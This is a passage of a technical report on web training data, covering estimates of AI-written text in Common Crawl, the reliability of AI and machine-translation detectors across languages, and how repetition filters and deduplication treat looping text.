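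Wikipedia matters more in small languages because it may be one of the few substantial sources of text. *MIT Technology Review* reported in September 2025 that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all of the roughly 1,500 articles in the Greenlandic edition, many of them with machine translators. The volunteer who ran the edition deleted most of the articles and eventually asked Wikipedia to close it. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. These are estimates by people who know the sites well, not systematic counts, but they are consistent with what Thompson and colleagues inferred from sentence matching. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so ad revenue can't be the only motive for publishing machine translations.

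### Text written by language models

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dating from January 2019 to August 2026. A page qualified if it had at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which excluded login screens, menus and most short posts. About 58% of the captured pages qualified. They counted a page as AI text if a language model had written it or only revised it.

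By this measure, the share of pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. In August 2026 the share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. It was highest, at 27.5%, on sites that few others link to, compared with 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites. A developer who favors well-linked sites should therefore collect less AI text.

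All of these figures include a correction for detector errors. If a detector flags a share $f$ of pages, catches a share $s$ of AI pages and wrongly flags a share $e$ of human ones, the true share of AI pages is

$$p = \frac{f - e}{s - e}$$

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model based on the same idea, with different error rates for different kinds of pages. To estimate false alarms, they ran the detectors on 30 crawls from before 2022 and treated nearly every flag as a mistake. Their main detector, a free model from Pangram Labs, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. These flags do seem to have been mistakes, since Pangram's newer commercial model checked 20,100 of the old pages and flagged only two, neither among the 1,593 that the free model had flagged. The free model's false alarms clustered on particular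 sites, so it may have been reacting to page templates.

The second detector, Binoculars, compares how well two language models predict a text. Visokay and colleagues ran it only on pages containing English, and they estimated with a statistical model that it did barely better than chance on real web pages. The 24% estimate therefore depends mostly on the free Pangram model.

### Why the estimates differ

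Other studies from 2026 report shares between 10% and 35%. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language websites from the Internet Archive, using the oldest archived version of each. They ran a commercial Pangram model on the longest paragraph of each page. By mid-2025, about 35% of new sites were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

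Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) analyzed 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl with the same free Pangram model that Visokay and colleagues used. Pew found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on one in ten pages from July 2026.

In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) classified whole websites instead of pages. They counted a site only if most of its informative prose came from language models. They found that 20.9% of English sites archived between January and July 2026 met this standard, up from 2.0% in late 2022.

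| Study | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All longer pages, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Longer pages only in English | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Pew Research Center | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
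| He and Govindan | English websites with mostly AI prose | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |

Much of the variation comes from the age of the pages. A 2026 crawl includes pages from 2010, which lower the overall share, whereas Dolezal and colleagues looked only at new sites. Pew Research Center also found 35% when it considered only pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The match is partly a coincidence, since Pew's figure covers pages published over more than three and a half years, while Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers sites that had just appeared. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples had a machine-readable date, and those pages may not be typical.

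Pew's 10% is far below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues found for English. The age of the pages can't explain the gap, because both studies used all the pages in a crawl and the crawls were about a month apart. One difference is that Visokay and colleagues excluded short pages, while Pew's method doesn't mention a minimum length. If the excluded pages made up 42% of English pages and were all human-written, including them would reduce 32.8% to about 19%.

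The cutoff for flagging a page also differed. Pew chose its cutoff to align the free model with a commercial version, and it flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues had a much higher false-alarm rate, which suggests a looser cutoff that would also catch more lightly edited text. They corrected for false alarms and missed pages, while Pew reported the uncorrected share of flagged pages. These differences could explain the gap, but confirming this would require running both methods on the same pages. The studies agree on where AI text is most common. For 2026, Pew flagged 9.4% of pages on .com sites and 0.8% on .gov sites.

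Agreement between studies is weaker evidence when they use similar detectors. Pew, Dolezal and colleagues, and Visokay and colleagues all relied mainly on Pangram models, so their results may contain the same errors. Pangram gave the two academic teams free use of its commercial detector, though both report that the company had no influence on their research.

The study by He and Govindan provides a more independent check because it used Binoculars. The detector's poor result in the other study need not undermine this one, because He and Govindan removed menus and other repeated material, kept only pages with at least 200 tokens of English prose, and combined the scores of 15 pages per site. In tests, their method wrongly labeled 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of machine-written ones. One of the wrongly labeled sites hosted the Bible, which is highly predictable to language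 models because it appears so often in their training data. The real share of AI-dominated sites is probably higher than 20.9%, since Binoculars often fails to recognize text from the newest models.

None of these studies measures how common repetition loops are. He and Govindan discarded pages with heavy repetition before running the detector, so a page consisting mostly of loops could not count toward their 20.9%. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether pages became easier to compress as AI text spread, which should happen if they became more repetitive, and found no relationship (a correlation of −0.02). But they compared monthly averages, so they could have missed a small number of badly looped pages. At least in English, the growth in AI text seems to consist overwhelmingly of fluent writing.

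### Do AI detectors count machine translation?

Pangram's detectors are designed to identify who or what wrote a text, and the company counts human writing as human even after machine translation. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 600 samples of human academic writing that had been run through Google Translate. The detector flagged one sample (0.17%), which the company recorded as a false positive.

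The training method probably encourages this behavior. In *Pangram Text AI Detector now supports Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, and more* (2024), Emi describes running a random part of the training data through Amazon's translation service. If the human texts kept their "human" label, the detector would have learned to ignore signs of translation. Emi also reports that the detector sometimes performed poorly on badly translated text, and suggests treating translations as a "third modality" between human and AI writing.

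Pangram hasn't settled how to treat human-written text translated by a language model. In May, it was still experimenting with ways to report such text (Pangram, 2026). *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026) reports that the documentation for version 4.1, released in October, lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope. For text that a language model wrote and another model translated, Pangram lists better detection as one of the improvements in version 3.1.

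The table shows how the two approaches would treat the same pages if someone repeated the sentence-matching study on a current crawl.

| Page | Sentence matching | Pangram's detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Human article, put through a conventional translator | Counts it if it appears in several languages | Rarely flag it |
| Human article, translated by a language model | Counts it if it appears in several languages | No settled treatment |
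| Language model's article, then machine-translated | Counts it if it appears in several languages | Should flag it |
| Language model's article in one language only | Doesn't count it | Should flag it |

The line between the first two rows is fading, because Google Translate itself now runs on Gemini models.

Pangram tested translated text on its commercial detector, while Pew relied mainly on the free one, as did Visokay and colleagues. Crawls from before 2022 give some indication of how the free model treats older machine translations, because they should contain a lot of non-English machine translation if Thompson and colleagues are right. The error rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated imply that the free model flagged almost none of the non-English pages in those crawls. Any old translations it did flag would have counted as false alarms, and the correction would have removed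 them from the estimate. The 24% therefore includes very little machine translation from before ChatGPT, but it may include some newer translations by language models.

### How reliable are the detectors outside English?

The free Pangram model performs poorly outside English, whether or not the text is a translation. It caught 36.3% of a test set of machine-written essays, news, scientific papers and other texts in several languages. Binoculars caught 15.1%, and even the commercial Pangram 4 caught only 70.8%.

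Pangram's own tests gave much better results. Emi reported accuracy above 99% in each of 22 languages, with about 2,000 documents per language. But the test covered well-supported languages, and all its machine-written documents came from one model, GPT-4o. Dolezal and colleagues also found no errors when they tested Pangram's commercial model on small samples of texts longer than 50 words in five languages. The lower figures come from a more varied set of texts, which is probably closer to what a crawler finds.

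A low detection rate makes the corrected estimate very sensitive to errors in that rate. With almost no false alarms, the formula reduces to $p = f/s$, where $p$ is the true share of AI text, $f$ is the share of pages flagged and $s$ is the detection rate. An estimate of 17.0% at a detection rate of 36.3% therefore means that the detector flagged about 6% of non-English pages. The same number of flags would imply a true share of about 9% if the detector caught 70% of AI text on those pages, or about 25% if it caught 25%. Visokay and colleagues give a range of 15.4% to 18.4%, which looks too narrow because the detection rate comes from a single test set of text by models from around 2023.

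English pages probably contain more AI text than pages in other languages. The two shares would be equal only if the free model detected about 19% of AI text outside English, roughly half the rate in the test. Its detection rate could well be that low in some languages. The test sets cover Chinese, German, Russian and Italian, for example, but not French, Spanish or Japanese, and 55.5% of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages the test sets don't cover.

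## How do filters find repetitive text, and what does removing it achieve?

Repetition filters measure how much of a page is repetition, regardless of who or what wrote it, so a looping translation, a list of advertising keywords and a hymn with a refrain can all fail the same rule. The filters discard pages that are mostly loops but usually keep an ordinary page with one short loop. Discarding the worst pages seems to improve benchmark scores a little, and it makes training more stable.

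### Counting repeated lines and phrases

Google built the C4 corpus from a single Common Crawl snapshot from 2019, using simple cleaning rules. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) summarize them in *The FineWeb Datasets*:

- Keep only pages that a language detector identifies as English.
- Delete lines that are very short, mention JavaScript or cookie policies, or don't end in a punctuation mark such as a period.
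- Discard pages that are too short or that contain a listed "bad word", the filler text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket.
- Remove duplicate runs of three lines.

None of these rules measures how repetitive a page is, but the punctuation rule can remove a loop by accident. A loop that runs to the length limit often stops mid-phrase. If the loop is on its own line, that line has no final punctuation mark, so C4 deletes the line and keeps the rest of the page. The rule does not remove a loop in the middle of a paragraph.

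DeepMind wrote rules specifically for repetition when it collected web pages to train Gopher, a language model described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). The paper gives two reasons. Very repetitive pages tend to be uninformative, and repetitive training text may be part of the reason that models repeat themselves. The procedure for each page is:

1. Split the page into lines, paragraphs and words.
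2. Calculate what share of the lines are duplicates, and what share of the page's characters those lines contain. Do the same for paragraphs.
3. For n-grams of two, three and four words, find the most frequent one and calculate the share of characters that it takes up.
4. For n-grams of five to ten words, find every one that occurs more than once and calculate the share of characters that they take up together. Count each character only once, even where n-grams overlap.
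5. Discard the page if any of the 13 results is above its threshold.

| Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Duplicate lines, share of lines | 30% |
| Duplicate lines, share of characters | 20% |
| Duplicate paragraphs, share of paragraphs | 30% |
| Duplicate paragraphs, share of characters | 20% |
| Most frequent n-gram of 2, 3 and 4 words | 20%, 18%, 16% |
| All duplicate n-grams of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 words | 15%, 14%, 13%, 12%, 11%, 10% |

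Many other developers adopted these rules. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) applies them before deduplication because checking one page at a time takes less computation than comparing pages. *FLUX* (2026), an English pipeline, uses all 13 thresholds unchanged.

### A page with one short loop

Suppose a 600-word page is an ordinary translation except that the system once wrote a four-word phrase ten times in a row. The loop is 40 words, or about 7% of the page. For simplicity, assume all words are equally long and nothing else on the page repeats. The table compares this page with one that consists of the same phrase written 150 times.

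| Measurement | Page with a 40-word loop | Page made wholly of loops | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent 2-gram | 3.3% | 50% | 20% |
| Most frequent 3-gram | 5.0% | 75% | 18% |
| Most frequent 4-gram | 6.7% | 100% | 16% |
| Duplicate 5-grams | 6.7% | 100% | 15% |
| Duplicate 10-grams | 6.7% | 100% | 10% |

The first page passes every rule, and the second fails all the n-gram rules. The 10-gram rule is the strictest here, and the phrase would have to occur 16 times for the page to fail it.

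Because the thresholds are percentages, a longer page can contain a longer loop and still pass. In Tang and colleagues' data, hallucinated translations average 839 characters and the others average 150. At those lengths, a single looped sentence would make up 16% of a 30-sentence page, and the page would fail. On a page of more than about 50 sentences, it would make up less than 10%, and the page would pass.

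Layout also affects the result. If the ten copies of the phrase are on separate lines and the rest of the page is eight paragraphs, ten of the 18 lines (56%) are duplicates. The page then fails the 30% rule for lines, even though the loop has not grown.

Rules for the most frequent n-gram and rules for duplicate n-grams catch different loops. If a 600-word page consists of one 30-word sentence written 20 times, and the words in that sentence are all different, no 4-gram takes up more than about 13% of the text. The page passes the rules for the most frequent n-gram but fails the rules for duplicate n-grams, where it scores 100%.

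Compression can also reveal loops. Programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short reference to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more than ordinary prose. Suppose the 600-word page has 3,600 characters and ordinary prose shrinks to half its size, a compression ratio of 2. The page made wholly of loops would shrink to less than 100 bytes, a ratio of more than 36. The page with one short loop would have a ratio of about 2.1, too close to that of ordinary prose to reveal the loop. The test should work better on a short stretch of text, where one loop can make up most of the words.

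### Why deduplication doesn't remove loops

Deduplication finds and removes text that occurs in several places in a corpus. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word English sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in C4. Models trained on such data copied over 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

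*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tests two methods of removing repeated text. One removes documents that are nearly identical to others. The other deletes any string of 50 tokens that occurs more than once, which could in principle shorten a long loop. For example, if the repeated phrase is five tokens long, a loop of 55 tokens contains the same 50-token string twice.

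Large web corpora mostly use the first method, with an algorithm called MinHash. In the version used for FineWeb, the program lists the distinct 5-grams on each page and converts the list into 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If $s$ is the share of their combined 5-grams that two pages have in common, the probability of a match is

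$$P = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

This gives 77% for pages that are 75% alike and only 5% for pages that are 50% alike.

The list contains each distinct 5-gram only once. A loop of four different words has the same four 5-grams after ten copies as after a thousand. MinHash therefore treats the page with the 40-word loop as almost identical to the same page without it. If the corpus contained both pages, MinHash would remove one of them, but it could just as easily remove the clean page as the looped one.

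Deduplication can raise the share of junk in a corpus. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. They then trained one model on the text that survived from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text deleted from it. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The surviving text contained more advertising and incoherent lists of keywords, probably because good pages stay online and appear in many snapshots. Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately instead.

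### Setting thresholds for other languages

Gopher's rules depend on splitting text into words, but Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words. For FineWeb2, which covers more than 1,000 languages, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) collected word-splitting programs for as many languages as they could. For the rest, they used the program for the most closely related language.

Languages differ in how often they repeat short phrases, and corpora differ in how much repetition they allow. *The German Commons* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed German text, allows duplicate 5-grams to take up 39% of a document, compared with 15% for Gopher, but limits the most frequent 2-gram to 7%, compared with Gopher's 20%. A repeated 30-word sentence can therefore fill more than a third of a German document, but a document fails the filter when a four-word loop fills 13% of it or less.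 The corpus's sources may explain part of the difference, since it also needs a rule for scanning errors.

Filters with the same thresholds can also differ in strictness. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) uses Gopher's thresholds, partly to prevent models from generating the same words repeatedly. But it measures the most frequent n-gram as a share of all n-grams, while Gopher measures it as a share of characters. On a page that only repeats one four-word phrase, the most frequent 4-gram covers 100% of the characters but makes up only a quarter of the 4-grams. At the same 16% threshold, the Japanese rule is much more lenient.

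FineWeb2 sets most of its repetition thresholds automatically for each language. The method measures how many standard deviations the English threshold lies above the English average, then goes the same distance above the average in the new language:

$$t_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{new}} + \frac{t_{\text{English}} - \mu_{\text{English}}}{\sigma_{\text{English}}} \times \sigma_{\text{new}}$$

Here $t$ is the threshold, $\mu$ the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suppose the most frequent 2-gram takes up 5% of an English page on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The threshold of 20% is then three standard deviations above the average. In a language with an average of 8% and a standard deviation of 6 points, the new threshold would be 26%.

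Penedo and colleagues calculate the averages from Common Crawl pages, so the threshold reflects the state of the web in that language as well as its grammar. This could be a serious weakness where loops are common. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the duplicate n-gram share is 100% on a fifth of the pages and 5% on the rest. The average is then 24% and the standard deviation 38 points, which puts a threshold of three standard deviations above the average at 138%. No page's share can exceed 100%, so the filter would keep every loop. I know of no language this bad, but the risk is greatest in low-resource languages, where machine translation systems loop most and nobody has tested the thresholds.

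 Swahili and Telugu are partial exceptions, because they were among the nine languages in which Penedo and colleagues trained models to test the method.

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a European Portuguese corpus, applies Gopher's two kinds of n-gram rule. *Mangosteen* (2025), a Thai corpus, rechecked Gopher's rules on page and word length and raised the minimum page length from 50 words to 200, but its developers couldn't afford to train models to find the best value.

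HPLT, a European academic project, gives each page a single quality score instead of applying separate pass-or-fail rules. Version 2 discards pages that score below 5 (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025, *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*). Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2026) explain in *HPLT 3.0* that the score combines signals such as length, odd content and the mix of languages on a page. They publish the scores from 5 to 10 with the data, so developers can choose a stricter cutoff. They also deduplicate across all crawls in every language except English, Russian and Chinese. On average, 73% of text segments are unique in version 3, compared with 52% in version 2.

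Some poor text still gets through the filters. When speakers of 23 languages read samples from HPLT 3.0, they marked an estimated 24% to 30% of Czech documents as unnatural, compared with at most 5% of English ones. "Unnatural" covers keyword lists, boilerplate and obvious machine translation, so these figures don't measure how many documents contain loops. The judgments are also subjective, with one Czech reader marking 34% of documents and another marking 1%.

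### How much text the rules remove, and what that does to scores

FineWeb2 gives the clearest removal rates for Gopher-style rules, averaged over its nine test languages. The FineWeb figures in the table come from English text that had already passed Gopher's original rules, so they measure how much more text a stricter rule would remove.

| Corpus | Repetition rule | Text removed |
|---|---|---|
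| FineWeb2 | English thresholds in every language | 26.4% |
| FineWeb2 | Thresholds set per language | 25.6% |
| FineWeb | Duplicate lines, limit lowered from 20% to 10% of characters | 12.5% |
| FineWeb | Duplicate 5- to 10-grams, limits lowered to between 10% and 5% | 10.9% |
| FineWeb | Most frequent 2-, 3- and 4-gram, limits lowered to 13%, 8.7% and 7.9% | 56.7% |

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) breaks the figures down by rule for a sample of 3.6 billion tokens. It lists 13.0% for Gopher's duplicate n-gram rules and 0.3% for the rules on the most frequent n-gram. The meaning of these percentages is uncertain, because the text describes them as removals but the table's caption calls them retention rates.

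Both FineWeb teams tested whether removal helps by training small models that differed only in their data. The FineWeb2 team compared seven versions of the repetition rules in each of the nine languages and ranked the resulting models from best (1) to worst (7). Models trained without a repetition filter had an average rank of 6.2, compared with 4.2 for English thresholds and 2.2 for the per-language thresholds described above. The English and per-language thresholds removed almost the same amount of text, so the improvement between them came from which pages they removed.

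The full set of FineWeb2 filters raised the average score by between 0.9 points (Thai) and 3.9 points (French) in the six languages with detailed results, on a scale where random guessing scores 0. That set also includes rules on punctuation, word length and common words, so the repetition rules may account for only part of the gain. *Scaling Language Models* also reports a large improvement from filtering, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the repetition rules either.

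In English, stricter repetition rules led to about the same scores as looser ones. The three FineWeb rules in the table led to average accuracies of 42.78%, 42.60% and 42.58%, even though one removed five times as much text as another. Of these, the team adopted only the duplicate-line rule. Together with two rules on punctuation and short lines, it removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The rejected rule for longer n-grams would have caught the page with the 40-word loop, because it allows duplicate 8-grams to make up no more than 6.5% of a page.

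These benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and reading, so they don't show whether a model trained on filtered text loops less. Li and colleagues found less repetition in models trained on less repetitive text, but they sorted passages by how repetitive they were instead of testing a standard filter.

### Repeated text and unstable training

Very long loops can also disrupt training. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the text, and the gradient determines how the model's weights change. A sudden jump in either is called a spike, and severe spikes can ruin a training run.

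While developing OLMo 2, the research institute Ai2 investigated frequent spikes in an earlier model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that many of the batches with spikes contained long runs of repeated n-grams. However, the same sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not a small one, or stop causing one after the developers shuffled the data. Similar sequences also appeared in batches without spikes.

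Ai2 responded with a filter that discards a document if the same string of up to 13 tokens occurs 32 or more times in succession. As a second safeguard, the training software ignores the model's errors on any such text that remains. In a comparison of two runs, this safeguard clearly reduced gradient spikes but didn't eliminate them. It had no effect on a separate sign of instability, a slow rise in the size of the gradient.

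This filter counts consecutive copies, so the length of the page doesn't matter. A book-length document would fail if it repeated a four-word phrase 40 times in a row, even though it would pass Gopher's percentage limits. The 600-word example with ten copies would pass this filter. So would a page with any number of copies of the South Crater sentence quoted earlier, because that sentence is longer than 13 tokens.

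*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in another model. Its developers traced two upward spikes in the loss at the start of training to unusually monotonous sequences, such as one token repeated across the entire context. Duplicate samples instead caused regular downward spikes, presumably because the model had just seen the same text.

Repetitive text may only trigger an instability that already exists. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested a rule that skips any batch with an extremely high loss and restores the optimizer to its earlier state. The spikes returned later in training, and the paper concludes that this kind of filtering treats a symptom. It didn't test removing repeated n-grams, but its conclusion fits Ai2's observation that shuffling the data could make a spike disappear. Ai2 also changed how it initialized the model's weights, and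 that change alone cut the share of extreme gradient values from 0.40% to 0.03% in a test designed to provoke spikes.

Later work on OLMo 2 still used the filter. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) trained a model with Ai2's settings after adding selected documents to the data. The software ignored 43 chunks from 18 of these documents. Two of them had only one chunk each and appeared once, so the model learned nothing from them. The study doesn't establish whether Ai2 kept the filter for Olmo 3, its next family of models.

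### Refrains, tables and looping translators

Repetition rules also discard good writing. In the King James Bible, all 26 verses of Psalm 136 end with "for his mercy endureth for ever", and this refrain makes up about 44% of the psalm's words. A page containing only the psalm would fail Gopher's rules for 4-grams, 5-grams and 6-grams. Songs with long choruses, timetables and tables of sports results can fail for the same reason. HPLT version 2 leaves out tables when it extracts text from a page, so it loses useful tables before any quality rule applies.

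Losing religious text matters most in small languages, where it may make up much of the available text. In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half of the documents come from Bible- or Wikipedia-related sites. Per-language thresholds should protect some of these pages, because refrains raise a language's average level of repetition, but they would also protect loops.

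Nobody appears to have measured how much of the removed text came from looping translators, but the amount is probably small for well-supported languages and good translators. The smallest M2M-100 model hallucinated in about 0.025% of translations between English and high-resource languages. At that rate, even if every hallucination were a loop and every web page were a 30-sentence translation, only about 0.7% of pages would contain a loop. FineWeb2's repetition rules remove about 26% of the text, so most of what they remove must have come from something else.

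That estimate doesn't apply to weak translators. At LLaMA-2-7B's loop rate for English-to-Chinese translation, about 36% of 30-sentence pages would contain a loop, although many of those pages would pass the filter. The rate could be as high or higher for low-resource languages. A developer could measure the amount of looped text by running the repetition rules on pages whose HTML shows that a translation tool produced them, then checking whether each repeated phrase also repeats in the source. The HPLT pipeline already looks for such HTML tags, but it removes the pages before scoring them.

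## Can fluent machine translation be detected in a corpus?

Fluent machine translation can only partly be detected. It passes repetition rules, so a detector has to rely on subtler signs in the wording or on evidence from outside the text. In recent tests on short English passages, trained detectors caught 58% to 97% of machine translations but also flagged 19% to 36% of human ones. General-purpose language models did little better than guessing in English.

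### Traces in the page and in the wording

Translation services often leave tags in the HTML of the pages they translate, and these tags are the easiest evidence to use. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (2011), Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues searched for them in web pages that Google had matched with English versions. Content from translation plug-ins made up 50.6% of the Tagalog material, 44.5% of the Hindi and 41.9% of the Galician, the three highest shares. These are shares of the matched pages, not of all web pages in those languages.

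The tags disappear when someone copies a translation into another page. Arase and Zhou (2013), in *Machine Translation Detection from Monolingual Web-Text*, examined 3,000 crawled sentences from pages without tags and found that 6.7% were clearly machine translations. They built a classifier that detects such sentences without the source text.

Arase and Zhou's method exploits a weakness of statistical translation systems, which produced phrases that read well separately but didn't fit together. A sentence might contain "not only" with no "but also" after it. They trained one language model on human sentences and another on machine translations, then scored each new sentence with both. They did the same for sequences of parts of speech and of function words, and they also counted split phrases such as "not only … but also".

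Most of the classifier's accuracy came from comparing a model of human text with a model of machine translations. With only the model of human text, it classified 65.5% of Japanese sentences correctly, the same score it would have got by calling every sentence human. With only the model of machine translations it reached 84.4%, and with both 94.1%. Using all the features raised its accuracy to 95.8%, while three native speakers who judged a sample of 700 sentences were right 88.2% of the time.

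On raw web pages, which are full of captions and product codes, accuracy fell to 80.6%. That is too low for a filter when machine translations are rare. If 6.7% of sentences are machine translations and the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds, about 77% of the sentences it flags will be human-written.

Newer translation systems make fewer of these mistakes. Aharoni, Koppel and Goldberg (2014), in *Automatic detection of machine translated text and translation quality estimation*, found that detection accuracy was strongly correlated with the quality of the translation system. They therefore proposed using detectability to measure quality without a reference translation.

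Other classifiers look for translationese, but human translations have it too. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) describes classifiers that were trained on machine translations and could then recognize human ones. The better version's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.81 for French and 0.85 for German. A filter based on the same signs would therefore discard a lot of human translation. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses this overlap by training classifiers only on human writing and human translations, so they can't learn the quirks of one machine translation system.

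Machine translations contain strong clues to their origin under controlled conditions. In *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation* (2021), a classifier given only the English output identified the source language with more than 99% accuracy on the largest dataset. But the clues change with the subject and source of the text. *A Parallel Corpus of Translationese* (2015) reports that accuracy drops sharply when a classifier is tested on a different corpus from the one it was trained on.

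### How well do current detectors work?

Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*. They used human translations into English, Spanish, Afrikaans and Swahili, and machine translations of the same source sentences. The English and Spanish texts included EU legislation and medical courses, and the English set also had conversational sentences. The Afrikaans and Swahili texts were conversational sentences and sentences from FLORES+, a standard translation benchmark.

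Seven systems produced the English and Spanish machine translations. Four were open models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters: Meta's NLLB-200 and versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. The other three were the commercial models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also used these three as detectors, giving them one translation at a time, without the source text, and asking whether a human or a machine had produced it.

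| Test text | Machine translations caught | Human translations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English, legislation | 16–23% | 26–32% |
| English, medical | 15–17% | 10–14% |
| English, conversational | 14–30% | 17–20% |
| Spanish, both subjects | 56–60% | 12–21% |
| Afrikaans, both sets | 23–33% | 18–22% |
| Swahili, both sets | 14–46% | 17–27% |

On English legislation, all three models flagged a larger share of the human translations than of the machine ones. Yemanberhan and colleagues describe the models as reliable at recognizing human text, but a model that labels most text "human" will get most human text right even if it can't distinguish it from machine translation. Adding six labeled examples to the prompt didn't help. The models then caught 5% to 34% of machine translations into English, and their detection rate for Spanish fell to between 25% and 41%.

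The trained detectors, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, did better. Both are multilingual encoders, networks that read a whole text and can learn to label it. For English and Spanish, the researchers trained them on 110,000 examples of EU legislation, with machine translations from the four open models only. For Afrikaans and Swahili, they had just 3,000 training examples per language, all from FLORES+. The table shows the results for passages of up to 300 tokens, usually two to five sentences.

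| Test text | mDeBERTa: machine caught | mDeBERTa: human kept | XLM-R: machine caught | XLM-R: human kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, legislation | 90.0% | 71.4% | 58.4% | 73.7% |
| English, medical | 80.2% | 67.0% | 96.5% | 75.5% |
| English, conversational | 70.2% | 81.2% | 95.9% | 64.3% |
| Spanish, legislation | 71.8% | 66.2% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| Spanish, medical | 82.2% | 73.8% | 88.8% | 71.2% |
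| Afrikaans, FLORES+ | 97.8% | 96.2% | 88.6% | 85.4% |
| Afrikaans, conversational | 94.8% | 93.2% | 81.6% | 78.4% |
| Swahili, FLORES+ | 74.8% | 71.2% | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Swahili, conversational | 63.8% | 60.2% | 86.6% | 81.4% |

Single sentences were much harder to classify, especially on unfamiliar subjects. Both encoders correctly identified about 60% of human translations in English legislation, but only 33% to 41% in medical and conversational English. The share of machine translations they caught changed less, staying between 69% and 76% for mDeBERTa and falling from 83% to about 70% for XLM-R. Unfamiliar subjects therefore mainly increased false alarms, although the paper's summary emphasizes missed machine translations.

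In every comparison, the encoders had lower recall on translation systems they had not seen in training. They caught 6 to 12 percentage points fewer translations from the three commercial models than from the four open models used in training. On passages of English legislation, for example, mDeBERTa's recall fell from 94% to 85%. Afrikaans and Swahili could not be tested this way because all their machine translations came from the four training systems. Their figures are probably too high for a real crawl, which contains output from many other translators.

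Longer passages improved detection in most cases, but XLM-R's detection rate on English legislation, the subject it was trained on, fell from 83% with sentences to 58% with passages. The paper doesn't explain the drop. It also describes the encoder results both as averages of three training runs and as results from a single run, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

All the human text in these tests is translated, and the translators may have produced some of it by correcting machine output. Most human text on the web is original writing, which the tests did not include. It lacks translationese and might be easier to recognize as human, in which case a filter would lose less human text than these results suggest.

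### What filtering does to the corpus

Suppose a share $p$ of a corpus is machine-translated, and a detector catches a share $c$ of that text and keeps a share $k$ of the human text. After filtering, the machine-translated share is

$$p' = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)k}$$

If 30% of a corpus is machine-translated, and a filter catches 25% of that text and keeps 80% of the human text, the machine-translated share of what remains is 0.225/0.785, or 28.7%. The developer discards a fifth of the human text to lower the machine-translated share by 1.3 percentage points. The prompted models caught machine-translated text and kept human text at close to these rates on conversational English.

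The table applies the same calculation to some of the measured rates, again starting from 30%.

| Detector and test text | Machine caught | Human discarded | Machine share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English legislation | 16% | 32% | 34.6% |
| XLM-R, English medical, sentences | 69.1% | 66.7% | 28.5% |
| XLM-R, English legislation, passages | 58.4% | 26.3% | 19.5% |
| mDeBERTa, English legislation, passages | 90.0% | 28.6% | 5.7% |
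| XLM-R, English medical, passages | 96.5% | 24.5% | 1.9% |

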